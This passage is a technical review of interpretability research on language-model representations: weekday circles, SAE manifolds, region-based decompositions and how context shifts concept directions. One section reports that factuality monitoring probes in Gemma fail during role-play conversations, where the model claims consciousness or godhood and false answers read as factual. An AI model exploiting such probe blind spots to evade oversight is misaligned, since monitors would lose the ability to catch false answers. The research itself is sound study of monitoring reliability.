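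They located the calculation by searching for a small subspace of the activation that changes the answer in the expected way when swapped between two prompts. At the last token, the month and the number combined at layer 18, but a circle for the answer was not reliably detectable there until layers 22 to 25. Swapping in the sum from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to a question about months. The reverse swap made it output 14 or, oddly, sometimes 114. This prediction held in over 60% of cases, and the model never output a month. 28 of layer 18's neurons performed most of this calculation, and setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

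Feucht and colleagues did find the circle at the token for the month or day itself, so the model may store the input as a circle and do the calculation elsewhere in another form. They caution that other models may use a different mechanism, so their finding may not apply to Mistral.

### Is there anything between the days?

A curve's tangents and intermediate points are meaningful only if the model represents something there. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that Mistral does. The activation moved slightly toward Sunday for phrases like "very early on Monday" and slightly toward Tuesday for phrases like "very late on Monday", as if the circle represented continuous time.

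Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubted the interpretation. The shifts for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The researchers also moved the activation along the circle, up to halfway to the next day, in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

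When a prompt left the day uncertain, as in "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Thursday", Gupta and colleagues found that the activations stayed close to one of the two days' angles and did not fill the gap between them. The activations also moved inward, to a radius 21 to 27% smaller than when the prompt clearly specified one day. The average of the two days' activations would lie near the centre, at the midpoint calculated above. Gupta and colleagues describe the geometry as seven spokes rather than a ring.

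Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28, using the size of the Jacobian between the two layers. The effect was smallest near the seven days and larger between them, so moving around the circle at constant speed changed the output in steps. Earlier work has associated such insensitive regions with the activations a model normally produces, but this link is not firmly established. Part of the pattern also came from the logits of the weekday names themselves. An earlier study found smooth changes when steering along the fitted curve, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to that study intervening close to the output.

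For weekdays, the displacement from one day to the next therefore seems more meaningful than the tangent. This may not be true of colours or temperatures, which vary continuously. Gupta and colleagues did not test such concepts.

Their last experiment tested how much the weekday activations vary across contexts. They took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the other six, which gave seven activations with the same preceding text. The activations for one day varied widely between excerpts, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius. Most of the variation was therefore a shift shared by all seven days, which cancels when one day's activation is subtracted from another's in the same context. The displacement from Monday to Tuesday may be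 much more stable across contexts than the location of Monday, even though it differs from the displacement from Tuesday to Wednesday.

### Why circles arise

GPT-2 has circles but can't calculate with them, which suggests that they don't arise because they are useful for arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circles from counts of how often words occur together. The theory starts from the same co-occurrence matrix M as Nava and Wyart's account of hierarchies. For two months, the entry in M depends approximately on the time between them instead of the number of steps between them in a tree, so March and May have about the same value as August and October. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.

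The effect of this symmetry is easiest to see with seven days. Suppose M is 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring days, 0.25 for days two apart and 0.125 for days three apart. Each row of the matrix is then the previous row moved one place along, with the last entry returning to the front. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are always waves. For day j, counting Monday as 0, their entries are

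cos(2πkj/7) and sin(2πkj/7), for k = 0, 1, 2, 3,

and the eigenvalue for each k is

λₖ = 1 + 2·[0.5 cos(2πk/7) + 0.25 cos(4πk/7) + 0.125 cos(6πk/7)].

This gives λ₀ = 2.75, λ₁ = 1.29, λ₂ = 0.48 and λ₃ = 0.36. The wave for k = 0 is the same for every day, so centring removes it. The two leading principal components are the cosine and sine for k = 1, which put the seven days on a circle in calendar order. They account for 61% of the remaining variance. The faster waves add oscillations in other dimensions, so the full curve bends out of the plane of the circle.

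Karkada and colleagues prove this for word2vec-style word embeddings. Years don't wrap around as months do, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. The researchers found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and, approximately, in the activations of large language models. A linear probe can read the year from a curved representation because a weighted sum of a few slow waves can approximate a straight line.

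When the researchers deleted all the entries of M for pairs of months, 1,000-dimensional word vectors still placed the months in the right order around a circle. The researchers attribute this to seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach", so thousands of other entries in the matrix reflect the time of year.

Only the language models change a word's representation based on context, and the theory doesn't cover this. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb. In one test, when the prompt made clear that it was a month, the circle of months became rounder from layer to layer.

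### Why the arrangement matters

The arrangement of feature directions contains information that a list of features leaves out, even if the list describes every feature perfectly. For example, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and moving them to new, nearly perpendicular directions would destroy that order. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of superposition, which treats any nonzero cosine between two directions as unwanted interference. On that account, it doesn't matter which features lie close together, so the move would lose nothing important as long as we knew every feature and when it was active.

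Correlations between features could explain the arrangement, and the theory of Karkada and colleagues derives the circle from such statistics. This explanation goes beyond the simple account, in which a feature's particular neighbours are unimportant.

How much this matters depends on how common such shapes are. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 groups in Mistral 7B, and only the days and months were clearly interesting. They say they don't know why they found so few. There might not be many more, or the others might have more than two dimensions and so be hard to recognise in flat plots. Researchers were also likely to notice circles because they knew about them from earlier work on small networks that do modular arithmetic.

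### How SAEs divide up a curve

An SAE must represent a curve with straight directions, and its entries can usually only be zero or positive. Four directions, 90 degrees apart, can represent every point on a circle. For example, the point at 30 degrees is 0.87 times the direction at 0 degrees plus 0.5 times the direction at 90 degrees, which requires two active entries with a total of 1.37. With 24 directions, 15 degrees apart, every point is within 7.5 degrees of one of them, so a single entry of about 1 gives an error of at most 13% of the radius. The training objective penalises active entries, so it can favour the 24 directions over the four.

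In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 or 24 dictionary entries on points from a circle. The SAEs divided the circle into arcs, and each entry was active on its own arc. Larger SAEs had smaller arcs, and the loss continued to fall slightly.

Michaud and colleagues worry that a large SAE could use its entries to divide a few common curves ever more finely and miss rare features. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curve with n entries falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, further divisions of common curves eventually reduce the loss more than new features do. In one simulation with a single curve, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in practice. Their SAEs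 stopped dividing up the circle when the points also varied in distance from the centre. Points on the weekday circle in GPT-2 vary in this way, which may make the problem less serious for real activations.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of capturing a curve or surface. A small group of entries can span the whole shape, like the four directions above, or many entries can each cover one part of it. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the researchers work, reports that SAEs trained on real activations do something in between, with entries that cover overlapping parts of different sizes. On a curve for temperature, for example, an entry labelled as cold weather is active at one end and an entry for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate,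 but neither shows that the two entries belong to the same curve.

This also explains why Engels and colleagues had to group entries before they could see the circle. They grouped entries by how similar their directions were. Goodfire instead grouped them by the statistical dependence between when one entry was active and when others were, and recovered a number of curves in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Regions with their own directions

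Another approach is to give up the single list of directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation space into regions, each with its own centre and its own few directions of variation. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), is a statistical model from the 1990s that needs no labels. It assumes that an activation x in region k arises as

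x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the region's centroid, and the R columns of the matrix Wₖ are directions called loadings. The vector z contains R normally distributed coordinates, and ε is noise that is independent in each dimension, with variances given by the diagonal matrix Ψ. The activations in a region therefore form a cloud with covariance WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ. The cloud is long in the directions of the loadings and thin in all others. Only the subspace that the loadings span is meaningful, because rotating them within it gives the same cloud.

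The weekday circle shows how this works. Let region 1 have its centroid at Monday, (1, 0), and a single loading, (0, 0.3), which runs along the tangent. Let region 2 be the same at Tuesday, with its loading along Tuesday's tangent. The noise has variance 0.01 in each dimension, and both regions are equally common. The activation x = (1.05, 0.2) then goes through three steps:

- Soft assignment: the probability that x came from region k is rₖ(x) = πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼN(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ), where πₖ is the share of activations in the region, Cₖ is its covariance and N is the normal density. This gives 98% for Monday and 2% for Tuesday.
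- Local coordinates: the best estimate of z in region k is (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ). For Monday this is 0.6, so the offset from the centroid is 0.6·(0, 0.3) = (0, 0.18).
- Reconstruction: x is approximately Σ rₖ(x)(μₖ + Wₖẑₖ), where ẑₖ is the estimate from the previous step. The result is (1.00, 0.18).

Enough regions of this kind can divide any smooth curve into short, nearly straight pieces. The direction of variation can then change from one region to the next, whereas a single mean difference gives only one direction.

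Shafran and colleagues trained twelve such models on activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten loadings per region. They trained each one on 100 million activations, computed on text from The Pile, a large text collection. They set the initial centroids with K-means, a standard clustering method, then used gradient descent to adjust all the parameters to make the activations as probable as possible.

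Some regions were narrow, such as one containing occurrences of the word "National", whose loadings separated sports leagues from government committees and historic registers. Others were broad, such as one for film and television genres. Gemma's regions were mostly narrow when there were many of them, while Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000. A concept often covered several regions. Emotions, for example, included separate regions for happiness and surprise. Of 670 regions the researchers checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

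Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of each decomposition people could interpret, weighting each part by its length. MFA scored 0.96 and SAEs scored 0.29. The comparison isn't quite even, because the criteria differed. An SAE entry counted as interpretable if its existing label fitted the text, while an MFA offset counted if the activation's neighbours in the region had something in common. Centroids also get a large weight because they include the component that all activations share, which makes them long.

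### Tests of regions against directions

A localization test checks whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information. Researchers swap that part between two prompts and see whether the answer changes as it should. Shafran and colleagues tested three attributes of named entities and, in a multiple-choice task (MCQA), the position of the right answer. The table shows accuracy in percent. DBM and DAS are both supervised methods. DBM learns a mask that selects components, and DAS learns a subspace.

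| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
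| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA did better than the SAEs on every task and better than DBM on five of the eight. It came close to DAS on the attributes but not on multiple choice. Neither the MFA nor the SAE results are fully unsupervised, because both methods used a learned mask, which for MFA selected the relevant centroids and loadings. The researchers also trained these MFAs on the benchmark's own training texts, which may have helped.

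Using only the centroids in Gemma left the scores for the three attributes almost unchanged, but reduced the multiple-choice score from 80% to 39%. The region an activation falls in seems to be enough to identify an entity's continent, while identifying the position of an answer depends on variation within regions.

For steering, Shafran and colleagues move the activation toward a centroid:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ, with α between 0 and 1.

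This avoids the problem of adding a centroid as if it were a displacement. In the earlier example of "hot" at (10, 1) and "cold" at (10, −1), moving "cold" halfway toward "hot" gives (10, 0), and the shared 10 stays the same. The change, α(μ − x), depends on the activation's position. But the path is still a straight line, so moving halfway from Monday to Thursday again leads near the centre of the circle, which steering along the curve would avoid.

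The steering test resembled AxBench. The model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated the text for fluency and whether the concept was present. The researchers tried 15 steering strengths for each of 250 randomly chosen centroids or SAE entries and reported the best result for each. In Gemma, the median score for centroids was roughly twice that for SAE entries. In Llama, it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Centroids also beat mean differences in most settings. Prompting and ReFT-r1, the trained direction from AxBench, did better than all three, and using more regions did not consistently improve the scores.

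Part of the centroids' advantage could come from the choice of concepts. Each centroid was tested on the theme of its own region, while the SAE entries and mean differences were tested on the SAE's labels, which may be harder to express. The prompt, "I think that", also favours the centroid method. Moving toward a centroid multiplies everything else in the activation by 1 − α, including what attention has gathered from the context, but this prompt provides very little context to lose. The ratings also didn't include relevance to an instruction, which AxBench had measured.

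## How context moves a concept's representation

Gupta and colleagues found that most of the variation in weekday activations between web excerpts was a shift shared by all seven days. A shared shift leaves concept directions unchanged. But a context can also move each concept differently or change which concepts lie close together, and either of these may change the directions.

### Shifts, separate movements and rearrangements

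Suppose "joy" and "delight" have the concept "pleasant", while "grief" and "fear" don't. The table gives their activations in a neutral context and in four others, along with the mean difference for "pleasant" in each:

| Effect of the context | joy | delight | grief | fear | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Shifts all words by (3, 0) | (5, 1) | (5, −1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (2, 0) |
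| Moves each word differently | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | (2, 0) |
| Rotates the whole arrangement | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, −1) | (2, −1) | (0, 2) |
| Rearranges the words | (2, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |

A word's displacement is its activation in the new context minus its activation in the neutral one. If v is the neutral mean difference, the mean difference in the new context is

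v + (average displacement of pleasant words) − (average displacement of unpleasant words).

The direction therefore stays the same if pleasant and unpleasant words move by the same vector on average, even if each word moves differently. Any difference between the two average movements is an interaction term between the concept and the context.

The shared shift can still cause a probe to misclassify words. A probe along (1, 0) with a threshold of 1 classifies all four words correctly in the neutral context, but after the shift it classifies all of them as pleasant. The rotation preserves every distance between the words but turns the pleasantness direction by 90 degrees, so showing that a context preserves the relations among concepts doesn't show that it preserves their directions. After the rearrangement, "joy" and "delight" are at opposite corners of the square, so no linear probe can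 separate the pleasant words from the unpleasant ones.

### A thousand words in six templates

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured the displacements of about 1,000 English words in 23 base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The models came from six families and had between 0.4 billion and 32 billion parameters.

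The neutral template was "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word. Five other templates emphasised the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The displacement of "piano" in the category template, for example, is the activation at "piano" in that template minus the one in the neutral template. The researchers computed displacements at 25%, 50% and 75% of each model's depth.

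They conclude that each concept moves in its own direction. Their main evidence is that the first principal component of the displacements explained only 7 to 15% of the variance, across four models and three depths. But principal component analysis subtracts the average displacement first, so a large shift shared by all words wouldn't affect this figure.

Another of their measurements suggests such a shift. The mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, so the typical angle was 38 to 50 degrees. If the directions were spread evenly over a high-dimensional space, the angle would be about 90 degrees. At 38 to 50 degrees, 42 to 63% of a displacement's squared length lies along the shared direction. Each displacement therefore seems to combine a common shift with a word-specific movement of roughly similar size, and the word-specific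 movements seem to be spread over many dimensions. Some of the common shift may have little to do with meaning, since the word follows a colon in the neutral template and another word, such as "of" or "about", in the others.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the word-specific part depends on the kind of word. They used human ratings of concreteness, in which "belief" scores 1.19 and "carpet" 4.96, and a measure of lexical density, which is high for words whose word2vec vectors lie close to those of other words. They chose the words so that the two properties were almost uncorrelated. The table gives the range of rank correlations over four models and three depths:

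| Property | Length of displacement | Angle from the average direction |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | −0.13 to 0.22 | −0.41 to −0.21 |
| Lexical density | −0.32 to −0.22 | −0.23 to −0.10 |

Words in dense neighbourhoods moved less, and concrete words moved in directions closer to the average. The correlation between concreteness and the length of the displacement changed sign with depth. The consistent correlations are weak, since a rank correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance in ranks. They also don't determine whether a concept direction changes. For example, abstract words could scatter more widely than concrete ones around the same average displacement, which would leave the direction from abstract to concrete unchanged.

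### Do different models move words in the same way?

The word-specific part partly carries over from one model to another, so it isn't random. To test this, Hu and colleagues set aside 20% of the words. For a test word such as "grief", they measured how similar its displacement in Qwen2.5-7B was to that of each training word. They then predicted how "grief" would move in another model by averaging the training words' displacements in that model, weighted by these similarities. The predictions correlated positively with the true lengths and directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, even after the researchers subtracted the average displacement from the directions. Shuffling the weights reduced the correlations to about zero.

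Words that move alike in one model tend to move alike in others, but this could be because they have similar frequencies or the same number of tokens. Shuffling the weights can't rule out these explanations, because it would destroy the pattern in either case. A comparison with weights based on the neutral activations would have shown whether displacements contain anything beyond the ordinary similarity between words.

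Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had displacements more like those of Qwen2.5-32B, the highest-scoring model in the study. This similarity had a correlation of 0.78 with MMLU score and 0.31 with model size. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that better training data could explain both the scores and the similarity. *Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models*, an abstract with closely matching results, suggests that the shared structure may reflect how meaning is organised. The models also learned from broadly similar text, which could explain the shared structure too.

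Hu and colleagues also found that different models arrange concepts in similar ways, and argue that concepts are stable because their relations to one another remain consistent. But each comparison was between two models in the same contexts, so the results don't show that one model keeps the same arrangement when the context changes, which matters more for a concept direction. Their similarity score, CKA, also ignores rotations, so it couldn't detect a direction that had turned with the rest of the arrangement.

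Templates make the comparison fair because they put every word in the same sentence, but they are an unusual kind of context. They name an aspect of a concept to think about, whereas ordinary text can change what a word refers to, as "hot" does in "hot dog". The neutral template is also a context, and all five of a word's displacements are calculated by subtracting the same neutral activation. If that activation is unusual, it skews all five in the same way, so agreement among the templates is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent results would be. The study also covers only English and doesn't test whether the displacements affect the models' output.

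### Prefixes and the directions they induce

LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, put the same prefix before many inputs and measured how it changed the final layer's activation at the last token. The cosine between the average shift and the individual shifts gives another estimate of how much of a shift is shared. For three prefixes placed before the names of 80 objects, this cosine was 0.56 to 0.80, depending on the prefix and the model. For a question about whether the prompt was malicious, placed before 1,800 prompts from 18 datasets, it was only 0.31 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.46 in Gemma-2-9B. The prefixes differed as well as the inputs, but the results suggest that a context shifts short, similar inputs more uniformly than varied ones. Experiments with single words in templates may therefore make the effects of context look simpler than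 they are.

The same paper also asked whether related contexts give related concept directions. One prefix asked whether an object is found in the desert, and another asked the same about the ocean. A third described a man called Bob, who travelled to Egypt and rode a desert animal, and asked whether the animal could be the object. For each prefix, the researchers sorted the objects by the model's own yes-or-no answers and took the difference between the averages for the two groups. The directions had these cosines:

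| Pair of prefixes | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Bob and desert | −0.04 | 0.47 |
| Bob and ocean | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Desert and ocean | 0.43 | 0.36 |

In Llama, the directions for Bob and the desert were almost perpendicular, while in Gemma they overlapped. Each direction predicted the model's answers for objects that the researchers had left out when computing it, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.95. Both directions also ranked "camel" above "lizard" in each model, so two directions can support the same distinction even when they are almost perpendicular.

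The two prefixes ask about different concepts, since a cactus is found in the desert but Bob couldn't have ridden it. The result therefore doesn't show one concept with two directions. The wording of the prefixes may also affect the directions. In Llama, the desert direction was closer to the ocean direction than to the Bob direction, although few things are found in both the desert and the ocean. The desert and ocean prefixes differ in only one word, so both directions may include something like "yes to a question of this form".

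The Bob direction is also estimated from very few objects. Llama answered yes for only 8 of the 80 objects and Gemma for 13, compared with 25 and 26 for the desert. An average over eight objects is noisy, and noise pulls a cosine toward zero. The safest conclusion is that the angle between two context-dependent directions in one model may poorly predict the angle in another.

### New arrangements learned from the context

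A long enough context can rearrange a model's representations of familiar words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "car" at random on a grid. (A different Park introduced the causal inner product.) The team generated a random walk by moving repeatedly from a word to one of its neighbours on the grid, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting list of words. To predict the next word, the model had to infer which words were neighbours.

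The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the first two principal components. With enough context, the plot for layer 26 looked like the grid. When they used a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, consistent with their ordinary meanings. In layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, as the researchers had arranged them.

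To measure the change without relying on plots, Park, Lee and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which is the sum of the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. For example, if "apple" is next to "car", "car" is next to "bird", and the three words are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If "car" is at 2 and "bird" at 1, the energy is 4 + 1 = 5. In the experiments, the energy fell as the context grew, and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. The words did not all collapse onto one point, which would have made the energy zero.

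Accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, and the turning point came later for larger grids. If the model had been remembering which words had already appeared once or twice, accuracy would have followed a different curve. The researchers propose that the model does something like minimising the energy, and they prove that activations with minimal energy would have the graph's shape in their leading principal components, provided the activations don't collapse.

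Part of this may have a simpler explanation. On a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so attention could make the representations of neighbouring words more similar even if the model did not represent the whole grid.

Park, Lee and colleagues also tested the days of the week, which already have a strong structure. They arranged the days on a ring in a scrambled order and generated sequences from it. The ordinary circle of weekdays still dominated the activations, appearing in the first two principal components, while the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model nevertheless learned to predict the scrambled order well.

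In this case, the context added a new arrangement without erasing the old one. Suppose Monday was at (1, 0) on the old circle, and the new ring has half the radius and lies in two further dimensions. If Monday is at (0.5, 0) on the new ring, its full position is (1, 0, 0.5, 0). A probe that reads only the first number gives the same reading for every day as before. But the direction from the average of the other six days to Monday is now (1.17, 0, 0.58, 0), which is 27 degrees from the old one. A direction computed in the new context can therefore differ from the old direction even though the old one still works as a detector.

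The same may be true of the unrelated words. The plots show only the two leading components, so the words' ordinary meanings could still be represented in other dimensions.

### Straighter paths in some contexts

Context also affects the path that activations follow from token to token. If the step from one token's activation to the next is (1, 0) and the following step is (1, 1), the path turns by 45 degrees. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged these angles over sequences of tokens in Gemma 2 27B. The paths for ordinary prose became straighter from the first layer to the middle layers, but much less so when the researchers shuffled the tokens.

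When the random-walk experiment was repeated on a grid of 36 words, the paths through new test sequences became straighter and the logits of the correct neighbours rose as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Across the five context lengths tested, the correlation between straightness and these logits was 0.99.

In a harder version, the walk took place on a hidden grid of 16 categories, and each step added one of four words from the current category to the context. The model gave higher logits to words from neighbouring categories, even for pairs of words that had never followed each other in the context. Copying earlier pairs can't explain this, though the words within a category, such as animals, were already related.

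Examples in a question-and-answer format had a different effect. In a task where the model had to name the capitals of countries, the paths through the fixed text between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the paths through the answers didn't. In a test with riddles, the paths through the answers became less straight after eight examples. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context. The evidence is correlational and comes from one family of models, but it suggests that a single geometric correction is unlikely to undo the effects of every context.

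### Factuality probes in a changing conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable a factuality direction remains in dialogue. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions on general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, following each question once with "Yes" and once with "No". They recorded the activation at the answer and trained a logistic regression on these activations to distinguish factual from non-factual answers.

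Their main measure is the margin, which is the probe's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over all questions. If the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the margin for that question is 5. If the conversation then lowers both scores by 4, to −1 and −6, a probe with its threshold at 0 would label both answers non-factual, but the margin would still be 5. A negative margin means the conversation has moved the two answers so differently that the wrong one scores higher.

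This happened in a simple conversation in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, and two examples of wrong answers followed. The margin on new factual questions then became negative. A direction for ethics, found in the same way, also reversed. Results for Qwen3 14B were similar but noisier.

In ordinary answers, the answer the model is expected to give is usually the true one, so a probe trained only on them may detect the expected answer instead of the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and found a direction that separated true from false answers in both settings. They tested it on two longer conversations, written with other models and inserted as if they were Gemma's own. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in the other it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually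 called itself a god.

The margin for general facts stayed positive in both conversations. But it became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The model's own answers changed in much the same way, as its accuracy shows:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
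| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

Particular answers changed position along the direction, but the whole direction did not reverse, since it still separated true from false answers to general questions at the same point in the conversation. The direction may represent something like "fits what the speaker would say here", which matches the truth for general facts but not for the topic of the role play. Training on opposite-day examples removed one way of confusing truth with what fits the speaker, but did not remove the confusion that arises in role play.

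Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to the role the model is playing rather than to a lasting change in what it knows, and several other experiments fit this interpretation. In a dialogue where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin rose and fell as the speakers alternated. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier answers, the margin partly recovered. A conversation that Gemma had produced itself had similar effects to the borrowed ones. Science-fiction stories changed the margins much less, even one about a conscious language model with the same name.

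Whatever the cause, a monitoring probe that passes its tests on short factual questions can label false answers as factual later in a conversation, and checking it on general facts at that point wouldn't reveal the problem. Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a truth direction without labels, did no better. Its directions often performed below chance on the conversation's topic, and sometimes on general facts too. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion version, so tests on small models could miss it.

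Steering can fail in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues found another direction at the token before the answer. Steering with it made the model more likely to say yes when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to say no to questions about chakras after the chakras conversation. For questions about consciousness, steering had similar effects with and without the conversation.

The study covers only a few conversations, and most are deliberately strange. The probe also reads activations after the answer has appeared, so the main results don't show that this direction influences what the model says. They also don't rule out that some other direction separates true from false answers on every topic throughout the conversation. Researchers could look for such a direction by training a probe on topic-specific questions from many conversations like these and testing it on a new one.

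### How later layers respond

A context could change how later layers respond to a concept direction even if it left the direction itself unchanged. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models the same three facts about links between points A, B and C, but varied the instructions. These included deciding whether a path led from A through B to C and deciding whether A was directly linked to C. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, perturbing one attention head affected a later head more than twice as much under the direct-link instruction as under the path instruction.

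In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers also changed the task without changing the text by adding the average difference between activations for "read fact 2" and "read fact 1" at an early layer. The models then answered according to the second fact, although the written instruction still asked for the first. The same attention heads now responded to different facts.

For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett then estimated a linear map from changes in one head to changes in a later one, once with the early edit and once without it. They used these maps to predict how the later head would respond when they changed a fact. In Gemma, the map for the matching condition had 53.6% less squared error than the average of the two maps, but in Qwen it had only 5.0% less. A single average map would therefore be a reasonable approximation in Qwen but a poor one in Gemma, at least for these heads and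 tasks.

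## What one average direction keeps of many contexts

Like the average map in Mohapatra and Bassett's experiment, a mean-difference direction is an average over contexts and can be a good or poor approximation. How good it is depends on how the contexts are distributed in the data and how well the per-context differences agree.

### The mean difference as a weighted average

Suppose a dataset contains several contexts, such as genres. Let pₖ be the share of context k among the examples with the concept, and qₖ its share among the examples without it. The centroids within the context are μ₊(k) and μ₋(k), and the per-context difference is δₖ = μ₊(k) − μ₋(k). The pooled mean difference is then

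v = Σ pₖμ₊(k) − Σ qₖμ₋(k) = Σ pₖδₖ + Σ (pₖ − qₖ)μ₋(k).

The sum of the pₖδₖ is the average per-context difference, weighted by how often each context occurs among the positive examples. The remaining term comes from context imbalance and is zero if every context has the same share in both sets.

We can add a third coordinate for genre to the earlier example of news reports and poems. Without the concept, news reports are at (0, 0, 0) and poems at (0, 0, 4). The concept adds (1, 1, 0) in news reports and (1, −1, 0) in poems. If the positive and negative examples are each half news reports and half poems, the mean difference is (1, 0, 0). If instead 75% of the positive examples and 25% of the negative ones are poems, the average per-context difference becomes (1, −0.5, 0), and the imbalance adds 0.5·(0, 0, 4) = (0, 0, 2). The result, (1, −0.5, 2), mostly represents "poem rather than news report".

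The imbalance term doesn't depend on the concept having any effect, so it can produce a long vector for a concept that the model doesn't represent. AxBench's training data were an extreme case, because a different model wrote each set.

Even when the data are balanced, the direction depends on the mix of contexts in the dataset. If both sets are 90% news and 10% poems, the mean difference is (1, 0.8, 0), which is 6 degrees from the direction in news reports and 84 degrees from the one in poems. Contexts in which the concept causes a larger shift also have more influence on the average.

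### What pairing removes and what it leaves

If both texts in every pair come from the same context, each context has the same share in both sets, so the imbalance term is zero. This holds even for contexts the researcher hasn't identified, which is the main advantage of pairing.

Pairing keeps any difference that recurs in every pair, such as the negation in "I don't talk about weddings". It still averages differences that may point in different directions from one context to another.

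Averaging can also remove a difference that is present in every pair, such as the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. In one question from a collection that researchers often use for steering, the model must answer A or B to choose between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. The two texts in a pair contain the same question but end in different letters, so each difference includes the difference between "A" and "B". Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised which letter stood for the intended behaviour. Half of the differences contain "A" minus "B" and half "B" minus "A", so the letters cancel in the average.

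Balancing the answer letters removed their average contribution to the vector, but the effect of steering still depended on the letter. The model was easier to steer toward the intended answer when that answer was B on questions about accepting changes to its goals, and when it was A on questions about being a language model.

### How well an average represents differences that disagree

Suppose the per-context differences are n vectors of length 1, and every two of them have cosine c. Their sum has squared length n + n(n − 1)c, and each vector's dot product with the sum is 1 + (n − 1)c. Dividing this by the length of the sum gives each vector's cosine with the average direction:

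√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n).

As n grows, this tends to √c:

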